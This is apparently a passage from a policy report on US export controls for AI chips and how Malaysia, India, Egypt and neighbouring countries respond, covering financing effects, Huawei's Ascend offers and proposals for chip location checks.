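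This advice arguably goes further than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of American goods, because leasing a room to a company is not the same as supplying it with chips. The advice closely matches the part of Article 5.2 on dealings with listed companies, so Malaysia is acting on that clause before deciding whether to ratify the agreement. But this is only advice, and the ministry promised action only against companies that had broken a law.

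The ministry also corrected the American list, on which BIS had placed three of the companies under Malaysia. It found that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was neither a Malaysian company nor a data-centre operator or tenant in Malaysia. The company is an Indonesian subsidiary. The mistake is minor, but a host government asked to act on American findings has reason to want the evidence behind them.

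Tan cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. An operator in that position cannot easily treat the listing as a formality, because following the advice would mean giving up a tenant that may fill much of its building.

### Stalled loans and falling shares

YTL Power, which holds YTL's data-centre business, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November, before BIS published the rule. Teoh attributes the fall to uncertainty about how much of YTL Power's business depended on Megaspeed, so the loss is a better measure of the scandal's cost than of the rule's.

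Banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stopped. They expected delays of up to six months while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. One investment banker said that once the United States opens an investigation into a company, "no lender will touch you". If that is right, Washington can cut off a company's financing just by opening an investigation, without proving a violation or persuading Malaysia to punish anyone.

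Some of the slowdown may have started in the summer, before the November rule, and that part should not be blamed on the rule. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026, according to Teoh, and RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). If the two figures count the same kinds of project, approvals fell from an average of RM48 billion a quarter in the first half to about RM28 billion in the third quarter, though large projects make quarterly figures uneven. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also describes an industry that already faced questions about financing and returns.

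The most pessimistic estimate comes from an unnamed person in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project. This source told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule. The source said operators had signed large electricity contracts in advance to fix the price of power, and had reserved half of the capacity for Chinese clients. They expected profits that could exceed the penalty for not using the power.

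That explanation also weakens the estimate, because if operators reserved power speculatively, some of the capacity might never have been built, whatever the rules. Malaysia's 117 approved projects have a combined maximum power demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in Teoh's report, and only 55 of them are operating. Much of the loss would therefore be planned capacity rather than working data centres.

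Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, gave Mustaffa a more moderate account. He said investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects that depend on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply could struggle to get funding. Tan has an interest in keeping investors calm, but lenders have good reason to be more cautious about such projects.

### Why Ascend would not keep the Chinese tenants

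*US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes part of the region's appeal as a place where American computing power could meet Chinese demand. Ascend chips are therefore a poor substitute for Nvidia chips in much of the business now at risk. Chinese AI companies rent in Johor to use Nvidia chips that they cannot import. An operator that replaced those chips with Ascend chips would be offering its tenants hardware already on sale in China.

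Exposure depends on who the customers are:

| Main customers | Effect of the November rule | Would Ascend chips help? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI companies | The chip supplier needs a licence above a low threshold | Very little, because they came for US chips |
| Chinese social media and shopping services | An exemption covers recommender systems | They may not need a replacement |
| American cloud companies | They avoid the new country licence if they report | No |
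| Other companies renting from a local operator | The operator's supplier needs a licence | Only if customers can move their software |
| Malaysian ministries | A local operator's supplier needs a licence | Yes, for small systems that run existing models |

The American threshold for Chinese customers equals roughly three racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would use less than half a megawatt, so it covers almost any serious AI company. Nvidia already limits its cloud partners to 49% Chinese business, according to Teoh. Under that limit, an operator with 10 megawatts of GB300s could rent almost 5 megawatts to Chinese companies, about 11 times the American threshold. Operators had accepted Nvidia's limit, which left most of their Chinese business intact.

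Huawei also has too few chips to supply tenants on this scale, but smaller Ascend systems could suit some operators. A Chinese cloud company might want Ascend chips in Malaysia to serve Malaysian customers, whose data could then stay in the country. An operator that has lost its Chinese tenants and its Nvidia supply might take Ascend chips rather than leave a building empty, but it would first have to find customers whose software runs on them.

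Replacing the Chinese tenants with American ones is more promising for most operators. The rule helps American cloud companies, and the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion against China's RM38 billion. But the switch would make Malaysia more dependent on American companies and weaken the neutrality that attracted customers from both sides.

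### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam

Singapore's main public complaint, made by its authorities on 12 November, was that their American counterparts had provided "limited information or assistance" during a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. Three of the seven blacklisted companies are Singaporean. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that Singapore is working with the United States on chip enforcement while its own investigation continues. Singapore therefore has reason to welcome better evidence of where chips go, but that does not mean it consents to any particular device.

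Thailand and Indonesia came under the same new licence requirement as Malaysia and Singapore, and the blacklist includes one Megaspeed subsidiary from each. An American listing is weak evidence of what either government would accept. Both had issued joint statements with Washington in 2025 that promised, in general terms, to cooperate on export controls. Those promises are weaker than Article 5.2 and would not settle whether an American server may check the location of chips in Bangkok or Jakarta.

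Vietnam was already on one of the older lists in 2023, when Nvidia named it, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as destinations that would need licences. It is not among the five countries BIS added in November. The new rule may therefore have changed less for Vietnamese buyers than for Malaysian ones, although the limit on renting to Chinese companies applies in Vietnam too. Vietnam also agreed in 2025 to cooperate with Washington on export controls.

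Huawei has looked for customers in Southeast Asia, including in Thailand, where it offered Ascend chips in 2025. It also reports strong regional demand for its new Ascend cloud service, but a customer can rent from Huawei and keep using Nvidia chips. A government that decided to buy Ascend chips after the rule would probably still be negotiating in early December, so the lack of a large announced order would be very weak evidence that none had decided to buy.

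Malaysia's reaction is a poor guide to the region's because the country has an unusually large number of Chinese data centre tenants, is in a tariff dispute with Washington, and had already promised to follow American export controls.

### What Malaysia has not yet agreed to

Malaysia told private companies to obey an American rule. Its data centres lose customers and loans as a result, but the rule does not put anything American inside a government building. With a location check, the chips would report to a foreign server for as long as they ran, and the cabinet could object to that even after accepting every limit on customers.

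Some of Malaysia's statements make location checks look more acceptable. Johari asked for manifests and names before accusing anyone, and Singapore wanted more information from Washington. Checks that shared their results with the host country would give both governments evidence they now lack, and would protect honest operators, who can currently lose their financing over a suspicion.

Malaysia seems to want to collect the information itself. Under the law it was considering before the rule, companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they bring in. This national register would serve as a sales report and an inventory, and it could become an alternative to a safeguard in the chip. The Chip Security Act would let the Secretary of Commerce accept statements from a trusted body instead of pings, and a Malaysian agency could ask to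 be that body. Washington would then have to trust an agency of a government that said at the start of November that it saw no reason to investigate Speedmatrix.

Nvidia may test operators' willingness to accept monitoring before either government does. If it counts YTL, one of its cloud partners, as a neocloud, the Fleet Intelligence requirement may oblige YTL to accept monitoring of its chips, whether or not Malaysia's government takes a position. An operator with falling shares and nervous lenders would find it hard to refuse.

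All of this evidence is very recent. By 5 December, the November rule had been in force for only 16 days, and Malaysia was still seeking clarification of its terms. Data centres with large Chinese customers need licences by February, and BIS could make location checks a condition of those licences. The first Malaysian operator to accept this condition might do so without the public knowing.

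## How did India and its neighbours respond?

India could hardly turn to Huawei for AI chips, yet it has accepted fewer American conditions than the UAE or Malaysia, partly because Washington has asked it for less. American companies also want access to India's market, and India does not yet need chips urgently.

### Why Huawei is a weak alternative for India

In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand on their disputed Himalayan border, and at least 24 died. The next month India's finance ministry required companies from countries that share a land border with India to register with a government committee and pass political and security checks before bidding for public contracts. In 2021 the government left Huawei out of India's 5G trials and told telecom operators to connect new equipment only from suppliers it had approved as trusted.

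These rules still allow a private company to put Ascend servers in its own data centre. But ministries and telecom operators are the customers most likely to want a small Ascend system for running existing models, so the rules keep Huawei out of the part of the market where it is strongest in other countries.

India also has a military reason to distrust Chinese chips. In July 2025 a deputy chief of the Indian army said China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the fighting that May. A ministry that used Huawei's Ascend chips would depend on the company for firmware updates, and few Indian officials would want to defend that choice after another border clash.

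Relations between India and China have improved since they agreed on border patrols in October 2024, and India could relax its rules. Limited supply would then be the obstacle. The Indian government's main AI programme uses about 38,000 chips, most of them probably comparable to the H100. If Huawei exported 5% of its estimated 2026 output, that would supply the equivalent of 44,000 H100s to the whole world.

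### The chips of the IndiaAI Mission

That programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore, a little over $1 billion. It subsidises the hours that Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies spend using chips owned by private companies it has selected, and does not buy chips itself.

The original target was 10,000 GPUs. By February 2025 qualified bidders had offered 18,693, of which 14,461 were already installed, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), the IT ministry's answer to a parliamentary question. Indian companies had therefore acquired most of these chips before the programme chose them. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists 12,896 Nvidia H100s and 1,480 H200s in this first round, together more than three quarters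 of the total.

The IndiaAI Mission's total had reached 38,231 chips by March 2026, according to the news agency IANS (2026). That is roughly a third of the computing power in G42's single licence of November 2025. Business Standard names only American suppliers: Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost* describes a later round that included 1,050 of Google's Trillium processors, the first Google chips in the programme.

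The programme now has more chips than its users need. A senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", even though users pay about Rs 65 an hour, compared with an average lowest bid of nearly Rs 115. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Those hours would keep 38,231 chips busy for only about ten days, although the approved total may leave out some of the computing for India's large language models.

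India can resist conditions without turning to Huawei because its demand for chips is weak. If extra chips would sit idle, they are worth little more to the buyer than their price, so the buyer would accept only light conditions even with no rival supplier. This could change quickly if Indian companies start to train large models.

The government's remedy may create a new problem with Washington. It is likely to encourage the selected companies to sell spare computing worldwide at commercial rates, and the customers who most need it could include Chinese AI companies that cannot import Nvidia chips. The November 2026 rule's limit on Chinese customers also applies to data centres in India. If Chinese tenants moved there from Johor, BIS might add India to its list of countries at risk of diversion.

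Indian operators should find the limit easier to accept than Malaysian operators, because they have less Chinese business to lose and their government does not want to protect it. They also already have some of the paperwork, because a 2022 directive from CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, requires data centres and cloud companies to keep records of who their customers are and who owns those customers.

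### India in the second tier

The diffusion rule of January 2025 put India in the middle tier, with a cap of about 50,000 high-end GPUs through 2027. Mathew (2025) points out in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* that the cap would not have affected the IndiaAI Mission at its initial size of 10,000 GPUs. But it could have constrained private buyers. At an April 2025 policy conference co-hosted by India's foreign ministry, an executive from an American semiconductor company predicted that India would soon exceed the cap (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The executive had a commercial interest in selling chips, but Google's later plans support the prediction.

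A large Indian buyer could have gone above the national cap by meeting American security and reporting standards. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, calculates that one company with validated status could have installed up to 100,000 H100s in 2025 and 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. The Trump administration dropped the rule before any Indian company had to decide whether to accept the standards.

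India objected partly because it ranked below countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom. The Trump administration accepted this objection when it withdrew the rule. In its order, quoted in Takshashila's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, it criticised the rule for "downgrading" dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

The rest of the complaint, which was the predominant view in India according to the Carnegie Endowment, was that the rule would hamper American technology companies as they built AI infrastructure and developed models there. The objection was shrewd because those companies were already lobbying against the rule in Washington. India escaped the cap without any known promise about how it would use or guard the chips, though the American industry's opposition probably mattered more than India's.

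### What India bargains with

ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, thinks India's engineers, data and large market make it indispensable to Washington. The market is the easiest of these to measure. Google plans to spend $15 billion over five years on a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Visakhapatnam, which it announced in October 2025, according to *India, US to ramp up trade in GPUs and data centre infrastructure* (Aryan, 2026). If its chips use as much power as Nvidia's, the site could hold about 500,000 chips, 13 times as many as the IndiaAI Mission uses.

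India's 2026 budget included a 21-year tax holiday for foreign investment in data centres to attract such projects, according to SCSP and ORF America's *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026). Once Google has built the site, New Delhi will have the same leverage over it as the host country had over Vernon's mine. Washington would have to consider that leverage before imposing terms that India strongly opposed.

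A chip becomes more useful as engineers write software for it. India's IT ministry cites an industry forecast that the country's AI workforce will grow from at least 600,000 people in 2022 to more than 1.25 million in 2027. As long as most of them write for CUDA and other American platforms, they strengthen Nvidia's main advantage over Huawei. This gives American companies a reason to keep supplying Indian developers with chips, even if the Indian government never threatens to switch suppliers.

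India's own chip industry is a much weaker bargaining tool. The government had approved ten semiconductor units by March 2026, but the most advanced factory planned, Tata's plant in Gujarat, will start with processes more than a decade behind those used for AI chips. The government acknowledges on its Digital India website that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". An Indian-designed AI chip would have to come from a foreign factory, and would probably still fall under American export rules.

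India can also use competition between American suppliers to negotiate better terms, as the mix of chips in the IndiaAI Mission suggests, but only where an individual supplier sets those terms.

### Trade terms and "abrupt cutoffs"

In February 2026, India and the United States agreed on the outline of an interim trade deal. Under the Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), they will "significantly increase trade" in GPUs and other data-centre goods and cooperate on export controls. India also intends to buy $500 billion of American goods, including technology products, over five years.

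The promise to cooperate is far looser than Malaysia's promise to align with American export controls. The statement does not require chips to be inspected or tracked, and one clause lets either country modify its commitments if the other changes the agreed tariffs. That clause soon became relevant. In November India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said the two sides could sign the deal only after Washington had put its new tariff system in place, according to webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary* (2026).

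One of India's trade concessions could make chips harder to track. India agreed to remove import licensing procedures that delay or limit sales of American information technology. In 2023 it began requiring authorisation to import laptops and servers, which gave officials a record of what came in. Malaysia has no such record. American trade negotiators wanted fewer barriers, but American export officials would benefit if India kept its record.

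India has also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the group as a way to promote American technology and contain China's, and expects Indian officials to welcome that aim. G42 had to replace Huawei equipment to satisfy Washington, whereas India had already restricted Huawei for its own reasons. India would therefore give up very little by accepting a condition against Chinese suppliers, and its acceptance would not indicate how it would treat American inspectors.

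On 15 November 2026, India, the United States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. The declaration grants no automatic access to controlled technology and bans no named supplier, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026). A day later, BIS published the rule that put five countries, including Singapore, under a new licence requirement. India was not one of the five, but its signature cannot be the reason, because Singapore had also signed.

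India's most direct demand so far is for reliable access. In June 2026, S. Krishnan, the top official at the IT ministry, spoke to American officials in Washington about India's access to Anthropic's models. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs", Krishnan said, as quoted in Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI*. Krishnan then said the US had assured India that access to technology, once provided, would continue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state, spoke more cautiously of a "gradual, measured approach".

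Indian customers regained access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on 1 July, but Washington kept its restrictions on the more powerful Mythos 5. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports Krishnan as saying that the ministry could test critical code with other models that were 60–70% as capable as Mythos. This alternative does not depend on Huawei and, although weaker than Mythos, it limits the harm to India if Washington refuses access.

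Krishnan also wants India to have at least three or four trusted sources for important technologies. For advanced AI chips, India can reach that number only by counting several American companies, and one decision by the US government could stop them all from selling to India.

### Would India let its chips report their location?

Because Indian buyers generally need no licence, BIS has had few chances to attach conditions to their chips. The Chip Security Act would change this. Neither the February statement nor Krishnan's reported remarks in June deal with location verification, so India's likely response has to be inferred from its treatment of other foreign technology.

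Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code to government laboratories for testing. The main fear was Chinese spying, but the rule applies to every maker. Indian officials could reasonably ask to examine American location software in the same way. Since 2018, the central bank has also required payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. A ping carries no payment data, but India may still want the results sent to an Indian server as well as an American one.

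Krishnan's objection to cutoffs applies much more strongly to remote disabling than to location checks. India would probably want a guarantee that the software could not disable a chip. The Chip Security Act does not give one.

Private companies may be the first to respond. IndiaAI rents its computing from operators such as Yotta, E2E Networks and Jio, so any location check would run on their machines. E2E's main business is renting out GPUs, and Nvidia may require it to adopt the Fleet Intelligence software before Congress or the Indian government acts. The Indian government resented its second-tier status in 2025, and would quickly notice if Jio had to accept location pings while Google vouched for its own chips in Visakhapatnam.

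### Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka

India's neighbours have closer ties with Chinese technology companies than India does. China Mobile owns the Pakistani phone network Zong, and Huawei built the camera and command system for Lahore's "safe city" project. In Bangladesh, the Chinese company ZTE built the government's national data centre with the help of a Chinese loan. Huawei and ZTE also supply equipment to mobile operators in Sri Lanka.

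As in Saudi Arabia, such contracts could make it easier to sell Ascend chips later. They do not mean that a government has bought any, because phone masts, cameras and ordinary servers do not need AI accelerators.

Pakistan is on the same missile-proliferation list as the Gulf states, so American sellers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips there since 2023. Pakistan could credibly turn to China instead, and McLean thinks this gives it bargaining power with the World Bank.

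The same threat would probably achieve less with chips. If Pakistan ordered a system like the one Huawei offered Egypt, its 2,008 Ascend chips would equal a little over 1,000 H100s, or about one part in 20,000 of Nvidia's output for 2026. The World Bank exists to lend to countries like Pakistan, but Nvidia has other customers waiting and would lose little if Pakistan bought elsewhere. Washington would have little commercial reason to ease its terms, and a security reason to keep them strict, since chips in Pakistan might end up in China.

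If Pakistan carried out its larger plans, it would matter more to American suppliers but also depend more on them. In May 2025 its government set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. If a tenth of that went to AI, it could power about 100,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. Huawei could not supply that much computing power in 2027, even if it expanded as fast as the high case assumes and sent Pakistan every chip it exported.

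## Do US conditions push buyers toward Chinese suppliers?

The displacement argument is that conditions on US chips drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers. If it is correct, a safeguard condition could leave the United States worse off even if most buyers accept it, because the few who leave would strengthen a rival whose chips carry no American conditions. No foreign buyer is publicly known to have left US suppliers for Huawei because of a condition. But Huawei keeps making offers abroad, and the US government responded immediately to its 2026 bid in Egypt.

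### Who makes the argument

In a February 2025 blog post against the diffusion rule, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expected customers in Tier 2 countries to turn to China because they would doubt that American companies could keep supplying them under a national cap. He called the rule a gift to China's AI industry and recalled how Chinese companies had spread their 5G equipment around the world. A month earlier, the Semiconductor Industry Association had warned that the rule would hand strategic markets to competitors.

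David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, judged chip policy by market share. In his view, the United States wins if most of the world runs on American chips and models and loses if most of it runs on Huawei's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said in May 2025 that export controls had failed, because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to 50% in about four years while Chinese competitors grew.

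These companies have an interest in looser rules, but they know their customers well enough for their forecasts to deserve a test.

None of these statements was about a safeguard in the chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* extends the argument to location verification. It warns that customers may come to see American chips as tools of US regulation, and that Beijing will portray even limited tracking as overreach. CSIS thinks European and Israeli chipmakers could also benefit by presenting themselves as neutral, but a European chip made by TSMC would probably fall under US export law too. CSIS's evidence is China's complaint about Nvidia's H20, the Clipper Chip of the 1990s and European doubts about an American fighter jet. It names no AI chip customer that has switched.

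### From a condition to a loss of leverage

The argument has four steps:

1. A condition makes American chips more costly or less attractive to a foreign buyer.
2. Some buyers choose Huawei instead.
3. Huawei earns more, and more developers write software for Ascend.
4. Ascend improves, so later buyers have a better outside option and Washington can demand less from all of them.

Any condition adds some cost, but that cost can be very small. IAPS estimated that the landmark servers for location checks would cost at most $12.5 million a year worldwide. If buyers leave over such a check, they will be objecting to the intrusion rather than the cost.

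The second step depends on how burdensome the conditions can become before a buyer rejects them. A large buyer stays with Nvidia even under quite burdensome conditions as long as Huawei can fill only part of the buyer's order.

Critics of the argument focus on its third step. McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations found that Huawei makes too few chips to supply China, let alone the rest of the world. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND raised the same problem in a January 2025 paper on the diffusion rule. Because Chinese customers already want more chips than Huawei can make, a foreign order diverts chips from them without increasing the total. If Egypt buys 2,008 chips, a company in China waits longer. Huawei's revenue rises only if the foreign customer pays more, and the US government might even prefer that the chips go to Egypt rather than to a Chinese AI lab.

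The effect on software would also be small at first. An order of 2,008 chips is about 0.13% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Most of the rest go to Chinese companies, whose engineers will do far more to improve Ascend's software than an Egyptian ministry could.

The critics' case weakens over time. If memory and manufacturing stop limiting Huawei's output by 2028, foreign orders could pay for additional chips. A small first sale also shows other governments that the system works. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target* attributes part of Huawei's rise in telecoms to small early shipments into markets its rivals had neglected. But Huawei could make as many phone masts as its customers ordered, and it can't do that with AI chips. The third step is therefore a weak forecast for 2027 but a more plausible one for 2030.

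### Refusing to sell and selling with conditions

Much of the evidence for the argument comes from cases where the United States refused to sell chips or limited their number. Huawei faces much weaker competition in those cases than it would if the United States sold the chips with safeguards instead.

In the invented example, Huawei's offer of 30,000 units is worth $400 million to the buyer. If Washington refuses to sell anything, the buyer accepts Huawei's offer. If Washington sells on conditions that cost the buyer $1 billion, the American deal is still worth $1 billion, so the buyer turns Huawei down. The conditions would have to cost more than $1.6 billion for this buyer to choose Huawei.

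Huang's figures for China mostly reflect Washington's ban on selling Nvidia's best chips there, not conditions on sales. They are also hard to interpret because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. When Washington allowed H200 sales on conditions in 2026, Beijing, rather than the American conditions, kept out about 600,000 of the chips by withholding approval.

Smith objected mainly to the caps, which block all chip sales above a limit. Microsoft was willing to keep the diffusion rule's security standards. His objection is therefore weak evidence that buyers would leave US suppliers over audits or location checks.

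A condition has the same effect as a refusal if the buyer cannot meet it, which may happen in February to a Johor data centre full of Chinese tenants. A year's wait for a licence also has that effect if a finished building stands empty in the meantime.

Conditions are most likely to drive away small buyers. Suppose a ministry wants 1,000 H100-equivalents, with the same invented values per unit as before. The American deal is worth $20 million to it. Huawei can fill the whole order, which is worth $15 million, or $10 million after the ministry spends $5 million on moving a program. The ministry's acceptance limit is therefore $10 million, or half of its surplus from the American deal. The large buyer, which Huawei could supply only in part, would give up as much as four fifths of its surplus. A ministry that cares strongly about sovereignty could easily value its objection at $10 million.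 But the United States would lose few sales if such a buyer left, at least until others followed.

### Huawei's offers abroad

In July 2025 Huawei had approached potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about small quantities of its older 910B chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Seeks AI Chip Clients in Middle East, Southeast Asia* (2025). The offers ran to a few thousand processors. Huawei was not willing to sell its better 910C abroad because it was making too few of them, as the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports, drawing on Bloomberg. Huawei's known offers and plans since then cover a wide range of countries:

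| Where | What Huawei offered or planned | Did local buyers of US chips need a licence? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 910B chips, July 2025 | Yes | No sale by August 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 910B chips, July 2025 | Yes | No sale by August 2026 |
| Thailand | 910B chips, July 2025 | Generally not until November 2026 | No sale by August 2026 |
| Malaysia | Ascend chips for a national AI system, 2025 and 2026 | Generally not until November 2026 | First announcement withdrawn, second plan undecided in September 2026 |
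| Latin America | Ascend chips in Huawei's own cloud, June 2026 | Not in most countries | No timeline |
| South Korea | First launch of its AI chips, late 2026 | No | Unclear |
| Egypt | 2,008 chips, August 2026 | Yes | No winner announced |

Huawei has looked for customers both where buyers needed US permission to buy American chips and where they did not. It plans to launch its Ascend chips in South Korea, which was in the top tier of the diffusion rule and whose companies can buy Nvidia's chips with few restrictions. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) links the launch to rising demand for AI infrastructure. If Korean companies buy Ascend chips, they will probably do so because Nvidia's are scarce or expensive, or because they want a second supplier.

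Huawei's plans in Latin America also predate the stricter American terms there. The company was already studying those plans five months before BIS added Brazil to its licensing list. Patrick reports that the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business described the Ascend 950 as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China, which suggests supply was a bigger obstacle than lack of interest.

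The table reflects Huawei's sales strategy more than buyers' preferences, and it includes only offers that became public. The 2025 offers are also a poor test of the displacement argument. Neither Thailand, which faced light American terms, nor the Gulf states, which faced heavy ones, bought the chips. A few thousand outdated chips may not have attracted buyers regardless of US policy. Huawei's offer to Egypt was much better.

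### Egypt's tender

In the summer of 2026 the Egyptian government invited bids to build its own AI data centres. Huawei offered 2,008 Ascend chips for a cloud to train models and two smaller clusters to run finished ones. The smaller clusters would use either the Ascend 950 or the older 910B. Bloomberg, which saw the documents, reported the bid on 26 August, six days before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo.

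Al-Eqtisadiah describes data centres for military, surveillance and other government work. Huawei's partner in the bid is iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition and surveillance technology. Both companies have been on the US Entity List since 2019. They offered systems that would use a national population database to recognise people and vehicles, and would combine information from across a city on one screen. One slide in their 102-page presentation showed the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security.

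By the usual measures, the 2,008 chips would match a few hundred of Nvidia's best. They would still have been important to Huawei, which had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal (Stan, 2026, *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*).

While the State Department was trying to assemble a rival American bid, its spokesman said Washington was discussing American AI with dozens of countries, including Egypt. According to Al-Eqtisadiah, this may be the first time the United States and China have competed directly for the same government AI data centre. It is not known whether American officials warned Cairo that using Ascend chips could break US law.

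Egypt fits the first steps of the displacement argument poorly. American sellers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips there since 2023, but theCUBE Research says this had not been a barrier, because hardly anyone was trying to sell them there. Huawei had worked in the country for 25 years, opened a cloud region in Cairo in 2024 and, according to Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*, planned to invest $300 million there over five years. Huawei seems to have found an opening because American companies had not made an offer, rather than because they had offered unacceptable conditions.

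Price probably doesn't explain the bid's appeal, although Mohamed Azzam, a technology specialist, told Alhurra that Huawei's processors were a cheaper alternative that might be easier to obtain. At the price Huawei was quoting in September, 2,008 of its 950DT cards would cost about $75 million, while Nvidia chips with the same computing power would cost about $12 million. Analysts cited by theCUBE Research say state credit has allowed Huawei to offer discounts of roughly 30%, which would still leave a bill of more than $50 million. However, Egypt has not disclosed the value of the bid, and Beijing could be subsidising it much more heavily.

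Financing may matter more. Egypt owes foreign lenders more than $165 billion, and theCUBE Research argues that an American bid priced in dollars could not compete without cheap loans. Its author sells advice on such contracts and has not seen an American bid, but the reasoning is sound. A government short of dollars may choose a more expensive system if it can pay in yuan over time instead of up front.

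Conditions could still decide which supplier Egypt chooses if Washington tried to restrict how the Egyptian government used the chips. theCUBE Research says neither side limits surveillance, but Al-Eqtisadiah reports that it is unclear whether Washington would rule out particular uses. If a licence barred military work, Egypt's army could not use the US chips, and Huawei would be its only large supplier.

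### The Nvidia project announced after Xi's visit

On 8 September 2026, a week after Xi arrived, Egypt announced its first large AI data centre, which will use Nvidia technology. Its target is 200 megawatts at a cost of about $1 billion. Lee presents it as Washington's victory in the contest with Huawei. The timing invites that reading, but this project and the government's tender are almost certainly not the same:

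| | Government tender | Nvidia project |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds and operates it | Huawei and iFlytek, in the known bid | Elsewedy Electric builds it, Cassava Technologies operates it |
| Main users | Government, including the armed forces | Companies and government bodies that rent computing |
| First stage | 2,008 chips in 12 months | 20 megawatts over three years |
| Chinese or American chips | Undecided | American |

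Vodafone Business, the third partner in the Nvidia project, will provide cloud services and find customers (Williams 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). Egypt had announced no decision on the tender by the day of the signing (Thompson 2026), and there is no public record of a winner since. Huawei may have lost, or the Egyptian government may still be considering its bid.

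The Nvidia project also goes back to an earlier plan by Cassava, an African technology company, which named Egypt as a site for Nvidia chips before June 2025, more than a year before the Huawei bid became public. Business Quest carried the company's announcement of its plans. Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa* reports a total of 12,000 GPUs for Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco over three to four years. An even split would give Egypt 3,000.

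The project's headline size is misleading, because the announced sums cannot fill the site with Nvidia's latest chips. The first stage will cost $200 million, according to AFP's report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). Saudi Arabia's Humain is borrowing up to $293 million for GPUs that use about 25 megawatts. At that rate, chips for 20 megawatts would cost about $234 million and chips for 200 megawatts about $2.3 billion, not counting buildings or power lines. Even so, if half of the first $200 million went on chips at the price implied by G42's licence, it would buy about 3,500, equal to 12,000 H100s, or about twelve times the computing power that Huawei offered.

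As of 7 November, Williams had found no reports of construction milestones or customer contracts. Cassava had promised to have Nvidia chips running in South Africa by June 2025 but did not start installing them until March 2026. Egypt's own project faces an electricity shortage.

The suppliers will still need US licences for the chips, and BIS can attach conditions to those licences. Nvidia could impose a safeguard that reports on the chips before BIS does. Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt’s First National AI Factory* describes the company as Nvidia's first cloud partner in Africa and mentions the demand for neocloud services. If Nvidia counts Cassava as a neocloud, it will require Cassava to run the Fleet Intelligence software on machines that Egyptian ministries may be using.

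### Did Egypt gain from Huawei's bid?

Egypt gained Washington's attention. After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met an American consortium of data-centre developers, according to state media cited by Lee. Later in September the ministry was preparing a cooperation agreement with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups (Whitehead, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*, 2026). In November an American technology company and a Saudi-backed developer announced a separate $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's new capital (XOL Africa, *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital*, 2026).

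It is much harder to show that the bid caused any of these deals. Cassava's plan came before the bid, and nothing links the November project to the tender. The bid may have sped up the Nvidia announcement, or the Egyptian government may have timed the announcement to reassure Washington after Xi's visit.

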